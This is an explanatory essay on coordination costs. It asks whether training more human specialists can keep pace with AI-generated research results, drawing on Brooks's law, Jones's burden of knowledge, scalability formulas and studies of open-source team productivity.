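# Coordination costs and the limits of understanding more by adding specialists

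## The question and the terms it needs

A coordination cost is the time and accuracy that a group loses because several people share its work. Members stop their own work to train newcomers and keep one another informed, and some of the pieces they produce separately do not fit together. These costs matter in deciding how large a team should be, and also in deciding how to respond if AI systems produce research results faster than people can absorb them. The obvious remedy is to train more specialists, meaning people who know one part of a subject well enough to judge new work in it. Whether this can close the gap depends on how much each added specialist contributes and how much work everyone else must do to make that contribution usable.

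### Producing, verifying and understanding a result

"Keeping up" with machines could mean several things, and mathematics shows the differences most clearly. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) tries to write down what mathematicians want from solving problems. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible. Wrong answers would count toward that goal, so he adds that someone must verify the solutions. Computers increasingly do this through formal verification, in which a program checks a proof step by step and certifies that it is correct. But a certified proof may be one that nobody can explain, so Tao adds that mathematicians must be able to communicate and understand it. Others must then digest it by using it in their own work, and finally it must enter the textbooks in the form that students learn. He considers this last stage the slowest and most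 valuable.

Tao expects machine-made proofs to pile up in front of every stage after the first, which he calls "proof indigestion". A public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao thinks many are probably correct, but no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and several submitters have said they are not qualified to do so.

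Extra people help with some of these stages more than others. When machines produce the results, production needs no extra people, and in mathematics a program can also do much of the verification. Understanding is the stage that would still need more people. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), another essay on the future of mathematics, warns that funding bodies may miss this difference and stop paying for human comprehension once machines both find and certify theorems. Both essays advocate human understanding as well as analysing it, so a reader may discount the warnings. The distinction still holds, and it applies well beyond mathematics, since a drug can pass its trials while nobody knows how it works.

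### Understanding in one head and in many

A person who understands a result can explain why it holds, apply it to a new case, find the error in a flawed version, and say what follows from it. A group understands a body of results as a whole if its members, by consulting one another, can do the same for any part of it, including the places where one part bears on another, even if no member could do so alone.

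Understanding more by adding specialists requires integration, which means joining what different specialists know so that someone can use or explain the whole. If it were enough for somebody, somewhere, to understand each part, one more specialist for each new part would always do, and the only limit would be the supply of trainees. The invention of the microprocessor shows why that standard is too weak. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) recounts it in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, drawing on a history of the device. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither man really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he was probably the only person in the world who did. Until Faggin joined them, the necessary knowledge was divided among people who had not combined it, and nobody could have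 built the device.

### The burden of knowledge

Jones explains this dependence on other people's knowledge by starting from the fact that people are born knowing very little. An inventor can inherit a factory, but she has to acquire an education herself, at a limited speed during a limited life. Each generation also adds to what the next must learn before it reaches the frontier of knowledge. Newcomers can study for longer, which leaves them fewer years to invent. They can also learn a narrower part of the field, which makes each of them less capable alone and pushes them into teams.

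In Jones's model the cost of an education is (b × D)^ε, where D is the depth of knowledge in a field, b is the breadth the student chooses, and ε is a positive constant. If D doubles and the student spends no more on learning than her predecessors did, she covers half the breadth. Narrower inventors have fewer ideas in the model, and those who crowd into the same specialty partly duplicate one another's work. Progress can still continue if the population grows, because more people make up for the smaller contribution of each. On this account, societies have kept adding specialists while the contribution of each has fallen. Jones points out that employment in research and development rose dramatically in leading economies while productivity growth stayed flat.

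His evidence comes from US patents granted between 1963 and 1999, of which the 2.1 million from 1975 onwards name their inventors. Three trends fit the argument:

- Team size rose from an average of 1.73 inventors per patent in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period. It rose in every one of 36 technology categories.
- Specialisation increased. Jones looked at inventors who worked alone and asked how often two consecutive patents by the same person fell in different fields. The frequency dropped by about 6% per decade.
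- Age at first invention went up by 0.66 years per decade.

The age trend is the least secure. Jones took birth dates from a public-records website, which gave a unique match for 56,281 of the 224,152 inventors he looked up. He warns that the matched inventors are not a random sample.

Patents that build on a larger tree of earlier patents come from larger teams and more specialised inventors. Surprisingly, inventors in these deeper fields hardly start any later. In 31 of the 36 categories, the average age at first patent is about 29. Jones argues that because people can choose their field, newcomers would avoid one that demanded years more study for the same income, so inventors cope with the extra depth by specialising more narrowly. Anyone adding experts to an unusually deep subject can therefore expect narrower experts rather than longer-trained ones, and more work to combine what they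 know.

Later studies differ on whether individual scientists are still narrowing. Risha, Lin and colleagues, in *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, studied 2.3 million scientists and counted someone as a generalist if no single field, out of 292, held half or more of their papers. The share of generalists fell from about 55% in the 1960s to 40% in the 2010s. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, reconstructed the earlier publications of a much smaller sample of established researchers. They found no clear narrowing between 2010–2014 and 2019–2022, and their estimate leaned slightly towards breadth. Over roughly the same years, the teams in their data grew by 37% and the topics of individual papers became more concentrated. The two studies cover different periods and measure breadth differently, so they may both be right. Specialisation could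 now be affecting what each paper covers more than what each person knows.

Risha and colleagues also offer an early sign that gathering specialists does not in itself combine their knowledge. They used the disruption index, which measures whether later work cites a paper instead of, or together with, the paper's own sources. As the number of fields on a team rose from three to ten, the chance that a team of specialists would write a highly disruptive paper fell from 5.5% to 4.3%, while the chance for teams of generalists held steady.

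### The rise of teams

Teams have become more common in research papers as well as patents. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, studied 19.9 million papers over five decades. Social scientists wrote 17.5% of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. Even in mathematics, which needs no laboratory, the share rose from 19% to 57%. Team papers also drew more citations, and their advantage grew. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000.

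Thelwall and Maflahi (2022), in *Research coauthorship 1900–2020*, extended the count to 88 million journal articles and found that coauthorship had grown in all 332 narrow fields they examined, with no sign of slowing by 2020. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) continues the count for computer science, and *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) does so for AI papers posted to the preprint server arXiv.

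| Papers | Average authors at the start | Average authors at the end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | 1.9 (1955) | 3.5 (2000) | Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi |
| Mathematics | 1.22 (1955) | 1.84 (2000) | Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi |
| Computer science | 2.6 (2000) | 4.6 (2024) | *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* |
| AI preprints | 4.4 (2021) | 5.5 (2025) | *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* |

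The burden of knowledge is one possible explanation for these figures, but there are others. Expensive equipment favours large teams, though it can hardly account for the trend in mathematics or economics. Cheaper communication makes it easier to work together, and some fields have become more willing to list contributors as authors. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi do not establish which explanation is right, but they do rule out the idea that teams grew simply because there were more researchers to fill them. In science and engineering, a doubling in the size of a subfield was associated with only a 2% increase in average team size.

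Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, analysed more than 300 million works and found that the long decline in solo authorship slowed, stopped or reversed in 23 of 26 fields at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Solo papers gained share in only 11 fields. The change was large in computer science and psychology, where coauthors often contribute code, statistics or prose, and absent in chemistry and physics, where experiments need people to run the instruments. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026) found a later reversal on arXiv, where the solo share fell until 2024 and then rose in 2025 and early 2026 across all eight main subject categories.

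The way teams divide work has also changed. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) analyzed contribution statements, which list who did what, from 117,211 papers in PLOS ONE. After ChatGPT's release, fewer people took part in each task, and each person took on a narrower range of tasks that overlapped less with those of coauthors. These changes were concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that papers whose text shows more signs of AI assistance tend to have fewer authors, although the link is weaker in the Nature journals.

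None of this proves that AI caused the change. The two studies of solo authorship and the PLOS ONE study rely on timing, and Zhang and colleagues report only an association. Nee and colleagues saw no systematic break after 2022 in their smaller sample, and AI preprints kept gaining authors. If AI is replacing coauthors, it matters for keeping up. A coauthor who wrote the code for a paper usually understood that code. When a language model writes it, the paper still gets published, but one fewer person may know how that part works.

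### A kitchen with a bread machine

Suppose six cooks are preparing a wedding dinner. Peeling potatoes is separable work because each cook can do and judge one part without knowing the other parts. Keeping nuts away from an allergic guest is not separable, because the cook who makes the sauce and the one who makes the pastry each need to know what the other is using. A link is a pair of people who must keep each other informed, and n people have at most n(n − 1)/2 links. Six cooks have at most 15 and twelve have at most 66, so doubling the staff can more than quadruple the links. Integration is what lets the cooks reliably tell the guest whether the whole dinner is safe.

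The coordination cost includes the hour the head cook spends showing a newcomer around instead of cooking, and the dish thrown away because nobody passed on a change. Software engineers know an extreme case as Brooks's law, the rule that adding people to a late project makes it later. Bianchini and Coroama distinguish the cost of reaching agreement when people share a task from the "handoff" cost of passing knowledge and half-finished work from one task to the next. Both count as coordination costs. An interface, which is an agreed statement of what one part of the work needs from another, can lower them. For example, a card on each dish that lists the allergens lets a waiter answer a guest without learning the recipes.

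Output by copying means increasing production by running more instances of the same AI system, without training more people. Similarly, a kitchen can double its bread by adding a second bread machine of the same model, without training a second baker or coordinating the two machines. Someone still has to know what is in the bread before it is served to a guest with an allergy.

The relevant comparison is between how fast machine output grows and how fast a group's understanding grows. Running more copies of a machine can raise output roughly in step with the number of copies, as long as the work is separable. A group counts as understanding a result only if it can explain, apply, correct and extend it. Suppose the group's understanding grows as headcount to the power g, the returns exponent. At g = 1, twice as many specialists understand twice as much; below 1, each added specialist adds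 less than the one before. Adding specialists will let people keep up with the machines only while headcount to the power g grows at least as fast as the output they are trying to understand.

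## Calculating what one more specialist adds and costs

A new specialist adds working time to a group, but spends part of it communicating with colleagues and takes up some of theirs. Several simple formulas use these quantities to calculate the best group size. Their results range from ten people to no limit, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about who has to talk to whom.

### Brooks's law

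The best-known rule about adding people comes from Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). In 1964 Brooks became manager of Operating System/360, the software for a family of IBM computers. At the peak, more than 1,000 people worked on it, and it took about 5,000 man-years between 1963 and 1966. It still came out late, needed more memory than Brooks had planned, cost several times the estimate, and did not perform well until several releases after the first.

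Brooks blames the habit of planning in man-months, as if twelve people could do in one month what one person does in twelve. That exchange works for picking cotton, where workers don't need to communicate. *The Mythical Man-Month* gives three reasons why it fails for software. Each newcomer must learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so the training effort rises in proportion to the number of newcomers. People working on related parts must communicate. And some tasks, including much debugging, must happen in sequence, just as a pregnancy takes nine months however many women are assigned to it.

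Of the costs of adding a specialist, communication grows fastest. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, because each person can pair with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. For a hiring decision, the increase matters more than the total. A newcomer to a group of n adds up to n links, so the third member adds up to two and the hundredth up to 99. Brooks warns that communication costs get worse if people must also meet in threes and fours. Ten people can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

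In Brooks's own example, three people are supposed to do 12 man-months of work in four months, but the work planned for the first month takes two. Nine man-months of work remain, with two months to go, so the manager hires two more people. One of the three veterans spends a month training them while the other two do two man-months of work, which leaves seven for a team of five. They would need another 1.4 months and finish a little under two weeks late, whereas the original three would have finished a full month late. Brooks nevertheless concludes that the bigger team is just as late, because someone must also redivide the work from three parts into five, which wastes some of what the team has finished and lengthens the testing. Training alone therefore does not produce Brooks's law in this example. The extra losses would have to come to about three man-months to make the bigger team a full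 month late, and he does not estimate them.

Brooks's law, "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", covers only projects that are already late. In the example, training takes three man-months (one from the veteran and two from the newcomers) when only two months are left. If the newcomers stayed for three years, the same three man-months would be about 4% of their working time. A group that follows a field for years can likewise spread the training time over a long period, although a specialist in a deep subject needs much more than a month of training.

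Brooks returned to the subject in *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*, a chapter he added to the 1995 edition. By then Abdel-Hamid and Madnick had simulated a software project in detail and found that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later, and that adding them early was much safer. Stutzke had tested a simpler model against a real project that doubled its staff after a delay and still met its original date. His model left out the extra communication because he thought it minor, and neither model accounted for redividing the work, which Brooks had often found hard. Brooks also cited Barry Boehm's data on about 63 projects. Boehm calculated a best schedule, in months, of 2.5 times the cube root of the man-months required, and found that hardly any project finished in less than three quarters of that time, whatever its staffing. A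 job of 1,000 man-months would have a best schedule of 25 months and would almost never take less than 19. Brooks stood by his law as a rule of thumb that would stop managers from hiring automatically.

Critics think managers rely too much on Brooks's law. One critic, writing in Communications of the ACM (2019), accepts that 36 developers cannot do in a month what three would do in a year, but objects to treating this obvious point as proof of the law. Steve McConnell, quoted in Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, argued in 1999 that the law applies only to the final phase of a project, and that managers of chaotic projects often do not know which phase they are in. They may believe they have three weeks left when they have six months, which is plenty of time for newcomers to become useful.

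### Working to a deadline

A common way to turn Brooks's reasoning into a formula is

t = W[1 − p(n − 1)/n + kn(n − 1)/2]

In this formula, t is the time until the work is finished, n is the number of people, and W is the time one person would need alone. p is the fraction of the work that people can do in parallel, and k is the delay each link causes, as a fraction of W. With p = 1 and k = 0, the formula reduces to W/n, the cotton-picking case.

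Suppose one person would need 1,000 days, the work divides perfectly (p = 1), and each link costs one day (k = 0.001).

| People | Days of divided work | Days lost to links | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| 10 | 100 | 45 | 145 |
| 20 | 50 | 190 | 240 |
| 45 | 22 | 990 | 1,012 |

A team of ten finishes fastest. Twenty people are much slower than ten, and 45 take longer than one person working alone. If a fifth of the work must happen in sequence (p = 0.8), the best size is nine or ten people, almost the same as before, but the job takes them about 325 days. The best size is roughly the cube root of p/k, so it grows slowly as communication improves. Cutting the time each link takes to an eighth would only double it.

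These results assume that every conversation holds up the whole project, as if everyone stopped work while each pair talked in turn. In practice, many pairs can talk at the same time. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) spreads the total communication time over all n workers, so the last term becomes k(n − 1)/2. With the same k and the same number of links, the best size is now about 45 people, who finish in 44 days instead of the 1,012 days the first version gives for a team of that size. For a research group, this second version is usually closer to the truth, except when a decision stops everybody.

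### Keeping a standing group informed

Specialists who follow a stream of machine-made results never finish, so for them the useful quantity is how much work they do per week. Suppose that everyone keeps in touch with everyone else, and that each link takes a share c of each person's time. A member of a group of n then spends c(n − 1) of the week on colleagues, and the group does the work of

n(1 − c(n − 1))

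people who have nobody to talk to. If c is 1%, which is 24 minutes of a 40-hour week, ten people do the work of 9.1 and 25 do the work of 19. Output peaks at about 50 people, who do the work of about 25. Seventy-five manage less than 20, and at 101 people nobody has any time left for work.

The same formula gives the value of one more specialist. A newcomer to a group of n has 1 − cn of the week left after talking to everybody and takes c of a week from each of the n colleagues, so the group gains 1 − 2cn. At c = 1%, the 11th member adds 0.8 of a person's work, the 26th adds half, and the 51st adds nothing. The 51st still does about half a week of useful work, so a manager who looks only at the newcomer's output would not notice that the colleagues together lose as much.

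In this model the returns exponent falls as the group grows, from about 0.89 at ten members to 0.67 at 25 and close to zero at 50. If everyone needs to stay in touch with everyone, an exponent estimated from small groups will overstate what large groups gain by hiring. The best group size is close to 1/(2c), so halving the time per link doubles the best size. At c = 5%, or two hours a week for each colleague, the best group has ten or eleven members, who together do the work of five or six.

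No real group reaches zero output, because people with 100 colleagues stop talking to most of them. This saves time but lets mistakes through. In the wedding kitchen, the pastry cook who skips the conversation about nuts makes more pastry, but the guest may end up in hospital. The coordination cost is then lost accuracy instead of lost time, so timesheets won't show it.

### Waiting for the person who joins the pieces

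A group can also lose time because many people depend on one. Gunther's Universal Scalability Law, which he developed to predict how computer systems perform as they grow, has separate terms for this kind of delay and for communication between pairs:

C(n) = n/(1 + a(n − 1) + bn(n − 1))

C(n) is the output of n processors, or people, as a multiple of the output of one. The coefficient a measures contention, the time they spend waiting for something only one of them can use at a time. The coefficient b measures what Gunther calls coherency, the time pairs spend making their copies of shared information agree. He compares the b term to Brooks's law, with people in place of processors.

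Gunther shows that the formula describes a repair shop where n machines run until they break down and a single repairman fixes them one by one. It gives the shop's output when all the machines fail together and each repair takes longer when more machines are waiting. The shop is a good model of integration if specialists replace the machines and an integrator replaces the repairman. If a specialist works for 19 hours on a result and the integrator then needs one hour to fit it together with everything else, the integrator's share is one hour in 20, so a = 0.05.

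If b is zero, more specialists never reduce the output, but it cannot rise above 1/a, or 20 times what one specialist would achieve, because the integrator is then busy all the time. If each new result may bear on the others in the queue, and the integrator needs 1% of an hour more for every other result waiting, b is 0.0005. Output then peaks where n is the square root of (1 − a)/b, at about 44 specialists, who produce less than 11 times as much as one. A hundred specialists produce about nine times as much as one. Staggering the work so that results arrive at different times would shorten the queue, but it could not lift the limit of 20, because the integrator's hours are limited. In a similar lesson for a technology executive, *Applying the Universal Scalability Law to organisations* says that a person who works at close to full capacity slows down everything that depends on them.

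Applying the law requires values for a and b. In *How to Quantify Scalability*, Gunther recommends fitting them to at least six measurements of output at different sizes. An engineer can take those in an afternoon by changing the load on a server, but hardly anyone can run the same research group at six sizes while keeping everything else the same. Gunther's proof also concerns queues, so applying the law to people is an analogy. Here, the law is mainly useful for distinguishing a shortage of integrators from a need for all members to agree with one another, since the two problems look alike from outside. Training more integrators can help with the first problem but does little for the second.

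### Why specialise at all?

All these formulas leave out the benefit of specializing. They treat people as interchangeable, so no one does better work in a group than alone. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1992) add this benefit in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*. In their model, a product requires many tasks, and the least complete task limits output. Workers start out identical, but if n of them form a team, each takes 1/n of the tasks and has more time to get good at each one.

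Output per person therefore rises with the size of the team, but so does the cost of coordination per person. Becker and Murphy include more than communication in that cost. Members of a large team have more reason to shirk, because each gets a smaller share of the result, and a specialist whose part is indispensable can hold out for better terms. Specialisation should continue until the gain from one more member just equals the added cost. In the version they use to study economic growth, net output per person is

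y = K·n^θ − λ·n^β

K rises with technology and with general knowledge, meaning the education that makes it easier to learn any particular task. The exponent θ measures how much people gain by specializing. λ sets the level of coordination costs, and β, which must be larger than θ, sets how fast those costs grow as specialists are added.

With the illustrative values K = 1, θ = 0.5, λ = 0.05 and β = 1, output per person is highest in a team of 100, where each member produces about five times as much as someone working alone. Either halving the coordination cost λ or doubling K raises the best team size to 400. Lower coordination costs and more general knowledge therefore both favour larger teams of more specialised people. The effect is much stronger here than in the deadline formula, where halving the link cost raises the best size by only about a quarter.

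Output per person is a sensible target for a firm that can form as many teams as it likes. Somebody trying to keep up with a growing body of results may care more about total output. In the original example, a single team's total output peaks at 225 members, although each of them produces less than a member of the team of 100. A plan to add specialists should specify which of the two it aims to maximise.

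Becker and Murphy use paediatricians as an example. Most do not specialise in one disease. They would learn more about it if they did, but parents often do not know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several doctors. Some paediatricians do specialise in cancer or liver disease, because diagnosing and treating these takes so much knowledge that specialising is worthwhile. Historians could also become more expert by studying only a few years each, but they would constantly have to consult colleagues who study the years before and after, so they choose longer and more self-contained periods. In law and economics, some people avoid the need to coordinate by taking degrees in both subjects. Fewer do this in health economics, because a medical degree costs so much more.

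These examples make the theory plausible but don't test it. Becker and Murphy admit that market size could also explain them, since a small town cannot support a liver specialist however easy coordination is. They also partly build in the link between knowledge and specialisation by assuming that general knowledge makes a larger team more productive. Their account fits with Jones's burden of knowledge, and it implies that growing knowledge can make narrower specialisation profitable as well as unavoidable.

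### Who has to talk to whom

For a standing group, the result depends most on how many colleagues each person must keep up with. The table below keeps the cost of a link at 1% and changes only the rule for applying it.

| Assumption | Work done by 101 people | Work done by 1,000 people | Best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone spends 1% of the week on every colleague | 0 | No time left | About 50 |
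| Everyone spends time on every colleague in proportion to the work they do | 50.5 | 91 | No peak, but a limit of 100 people's work |
| Each person's contacts grow as the square root of headcount | 91 | 684 | About 4,400 |
| Everyone has ten contacts | 91 | 900 | No limit |

In the second row, a link takes 24 minutes for every 40 hours of actual work instead of 24 minutes every week. People who get less done have less to tell their colleagues, so coordination can never take up the whole week. The last two rows drop the assumption that everyone must talk to everyone, which makes by far the largest difference. With ten contacts each, a thousand specialists spend only a tenth of their time coordinating.

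Whether specialists can manage with about ten contacts each depends on the subject. If each new part of a field bears on about ten others, however large the field becomes, ten contacts are enough and the number of specialists can grow with the work. If each new part may bear on all the rest, people who talk to only ten colleagues will miss some of the connections, and the group will no longer understand the whole. Even within software, Scholtes and colleagues (2016) found large differences in how much developers work on the same code, as they report in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*. Interfaces, chains of command and the "surgical team" that Brooks recommends, in which one person designs and the others assist, can remove some of the links between people.

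A group can estimate c from its calendars and messages. Over several ordinary weeks, it adds up the hours each person spends keeping others informed: status meetings, updates, handovers, and reading colleagues' drafts to check for conflicts. It leaves out conversations in which people solve a problem together, because those are part of the work. Dividing the average weekly hours per person by the length of the working week gives the share of time spent on coordination, and dividing that share by n − 1 gives c. In a group of twelve where people spend six hours of a 40-hour week this way, coordination takes 15% of their time, so c is 15% divided by 11, or about 1.4%. If everyone must stay in touch with everyone else, the best size for this group is about 37.

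If every member reports for five minutes at a weekly meeting, c is about 0.2%. That meeting alone would put the best size near 240 people, who would each spend 20 hours a week in it.

The message log shows how many colleagues each person actually deals with, which the calendar may hide. Suppose each person in the group of twelve deals with only four others, and newcomers would do the same. The group would then keep 85% of its time for work at any size, and the figure of 37 would no longer apply. Average hours at one headcount can't show whether coordination grows with the group, but hours from an earlier period can help. If the group had eight members last year, they would have averaged about 3.8 hours a week on coordination if everyone talked to everyone, but six if each person had a fixed number of contacts.

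## Checking the calculation against measured groups

Choosing among these formulas requires measurements of group output. The key measure is the returns exponent g, which is 1 when output grows in proportion to headcount. If doubling a group's size raises its output by only 62%, g is 0.7, and the group would need 2.7 times as many people to double its output. Estimates of g for collections of software projects range from 0.14 to 1.33, and much of the variation depends on how the researchers counted people.

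### Pulling on a rope

*From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, by Scholtes and colleagues, describes experiments that the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann published in 1913. He had groups of workers pull on a rope together and found that each person pulled less as the group grew. He thought the main reason was that larger groups are harder to coordinate, but he also suspected that their members were less motivated.

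In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner called this kind of shortfall process loss, the gap between what a group's members could achieve together and what they do achieve. Suppose eight men can each pull 50 kilograms alone, so together they could pull 400. If they manage only 300, the process loss is 100 kilograms and g is about 0.86. The men may be pulling at slightly different moments, or each may be trying less hard, but we cannot tell which from the total alone.

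Alan Ingham and colleagues separated lost effort from poor coordination in 1974 by having one person pull alone while he believed that others were pulling with him. He had nobody to coordinate with, so any drop in force had to come from reduced effort. If each man in the example pulls 45 kilograms instead of 50 when he thinks he has seven partners, lost effort accounts for 40 of the missing 100 kilograms and poor coordination for the other 60.

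Psychologists now call the drop in effort social loafing. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* reviews findings of it in many settings and cultures, generally where individuals are not accountable for their own contributions. Lost effort and lost coordination need different remedies. If two referees each skim a long proof because they assume the other will check it properly, more meetings won't help, but making each referee sign for particular pages might. Rope pulling also leaves out most of the overhead specialists face, since pullers need no training and have nothing to explain to one another.

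### Two people and one photograph

Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2020), in *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, used a task that requires some knowledge. They asked 195 people in Oxford to classify photographs from motion-triggered cameras in Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. For each one, participants had to spot any animals, count them, name their species, describe their behaviour and say whether young were present.

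Everyone first practised alone for 30 minutes. About half practised on eight species of antelope that look alike, and the others mainly on animals that are easier to tell apart, such as baboons and lions. Everyone then took a 45-minute test using the antelope photographs, with 49 people working alone and the rest in 73 pairs who had to agree on every answer. Nobody learned whether their answers were right. The researchers scored the answers against the combined answers of at least 25 earlier volunteers per photograph.

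In the last third of the test, pairs classified photographs significantly more slowly than two comparable people working separately, whatever practice they had had, so the exponent g was below 1. A pair may still have classified more photographs than one person, because the researchers measured each pair against the combined earlier speed of its two members.

Working with a partner improved accuracy only on the hardest of the five questions, naming the species, and only for some people. Participants who had not practised on antelopes did better with a partner who had than they did alone or with another novice. When both partners had practised on antelopes, neither gained from working with the other. By the end of the test, their accuracy had risen 24% from its starting level, compared with 40% for people with the same practice who worked alone.

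Straub and colleagues conclude that a manager should usually train people and let them work separately, and should pair novices with experts when accuracy matters more than speed and not everyone can be trained. However, their "experts" had practised for only half an hour, and none of the participants claimed real expertise in zoology. Both members of a pair also looked at the same photograph, so they did not divide the work. The experiment is therefore better evidence about second opinions than about teams whose members know different things. If two qualified reviewers must agree on every result from an AI system, they will probably get through fewer results than if each takes half.

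### Opposite answers from open-source software

Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve, let researchers study much larger groups. These projects keep a public record of each change, or "commit", with its date and the person who made it.

In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) analysed 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of active developers in each window with the number of commits. On average g was about 4/3, so twice as many active developers made 2.5 times as many commits. For the Apache web server, g was about 1.5.

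They offer two explanations. One is that work prompts more work, as when a developer fixes a bug in a colleague's commit or builds on a new feature. The other, which requires no collaboration, is that a few developers make enormous numbers of commits, and a larger group is more likely to include one. Suppose the share of developers who make more than r commits falls as 1/r^μ. The busiest of c developers will then typically make about c^(1/μ) commits. If μ is below 1, that one person contributes a substantial part of the total, so the total grows at the same rate. A μ of 0.75 would give the average exponent of 4/3.

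For Apache, Sornette and colleagues estimate μ at 0.92. That would give g of only about 1.1, so a few exceptional people do not seem to explain the measured 1.5 by themselves. Where exceptional people do explain the measured g, they would contribute just as much on separate projects. An organisation that hired more developers would be more likely to find an exceptional one, but it would gain nothing by putting them all in the same team.

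In *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, Scholtes and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from 58 popular projects, each with more than 50 contributors. Output per team member fell as the team grew in every project. They considered commits too variable in size to be a fair measure of output, so they counted the characters each commit changed. Their measure of team size included everyone who had made a commit in the past 295 days, because developers who had been inactive for longer had less than a 10% chance of returning. They then compared team size with output in a single week.

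Output per member fell steeply as teams grew. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016), a reply to this criticism, gives the exponents for output per member as −0.86 for changed text and −0.75 for commits. Adding 1 to each gives g, the exponent for the whole team's output, which is 0.14 for text and 0.25 for commits. Doubling such a team would add about 10% to the text it changes each week and 19% to its commits.

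Maillart and Sornette argue that both sides may be right about the projects each studied, if adding people helps small groups and hurts large ones. Their exponent falls as groups grow, and fluctuates around 1 or less once more than 30 to 50 developers are active in the same five days. Most of their projects were smaller than any Scholtes and colleagues selected.

### How one project can yield both results

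The way researchers count people can also produce the disagreement. For example, a project might have four developers, two of whom are active in quiet weeks and make five commits each. In busy weeks before a release, all four are active and make ten each. Twice as many active developers make four times as many commits, 40 instead of 10, so g appears to be 2. But nobody has joined the project, and the increase came from the release, which made more of the developers active and made each of them work harder.

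Then the project becomes well known, and over the next 42 weeks 36 outsiders send in one small fix each while the original four carry on as before. If we count everyone who contributed over the whole period, the team has grown from 4 to 40. If quiet and busy weeks alternate, average weekly output has risen only from 25 commits to about 26, so g is now close to zero. The four developers may not have lost any time, even though a value this low suggests a severe coordination problem. Neither calculation measures what a fifth committed developer would add.

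Scholtes and colleagues repeated their analysis without people who had made only one commit, and output per member still fell. That excludes the outsiders in this example, but it would not exclude people who made two or three small fixes, each of whom counts as a team member for 295 days after their latest fix.

The choice of output measure can also reverse the result. Suppose four developers each make ten commits a week, averaging 300 changed characters per commit. The team grows to eight, and to avoid clashes its members submit their work in smaller pieces, each making 15 commits a week of 120 characters. The number of commits triples from 40 to 120, which gives g of about 1.6, but the amount of changed text rises only from 12,000 to 14,400 characters, which gives about 0.26. Scholtes and colleagues warn of this effect. In their data, however, output per member fell on both measures, so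 counting commits cannot fully explain the dispute.

### Repeating the measurements

In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) applied each method to both sets of projects to test how much the choice of projects mattered. The table shows how many projects had g above 1. They located 159 of the 164 projects in the first column, and the method of Sornette and colleagues gave no result for 11 of those 159.

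| Method | Projects chosen by Sornette and colleagues | Projects chosen by Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

The method matters much more than the projects. Gut and Goldman found a source of bias in each analysis. They could reproduce Sornette and colleagues' results only by leaving out every 250-day period in which the relationship between people and output was not statistically significant. This removes many of the low exponents and raises the average. Scholtes and colleagues included the earliest days of each project, when developers often upload code that they wrote before the project became public. A very small team then appears to have produced a huge amount in one week, which makes the later, larger team look unproductive.

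Correcting both problems only narrows the gap. Without the filter, the method of Sornette and colleagues still gives g above 1 in 85% of all projects. The method of Scholtes and colleagues does so in 37% when the first 330 days are excluded. Gut and Goldman did not test the effect of counting people over five days instead of 295. The example of the four developers suggests that this difference could account for much of the remaining gap.

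Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights*, avoid the mismatch by measuring people and output over the same 42 weeks. All but the first author had also worked on the study by Scholtes and colleagues, so their study is not an independent check, but its design is considerably better. They first removed personal, inactive and duplicate projects. Of the roughly 162,000 left, nearly 96,000 had only two to four members and just 28 had more than 871. Because a random sample would have consisted mostly of tiny teams, they drew projects from ten size bands, which gave 201 projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. To limit the effect of uploads and automated changes, they left out the largest and smallest 2.5% of commits.

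They then measured output in eight ways, including commits, lines, characters and the complexity of the code. Output per member fell as team size increased on all eight measures. The exponents range from −0.20 to −0.34, so g for the whole team lies between 0.66 and 0.80. A team twice as large therefore produces 58% to 74% more in total.

When Gote and colleagues compare teams whose members edit the code of the same number of colleagues, and edit other people's code equally often, the loss is greater and g drops to between 0.48 and 0.64. The range without these adjustments is probably more useful for a hiring decision, because new members usually change who works with whom, and a plan has to allow for that. A developer who writes more code is also likely to edit code written by more colleagues, so the number of colleagues is partly a measure of output.

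In the unadjusted comparison, team size accounts for only 2% to 11% of the variation in output per member between projects. Among small teams, the most productive members on average produce thousands of times as much as the least productive. These exponents are therefore unlikely to predict a particular group's output closely.

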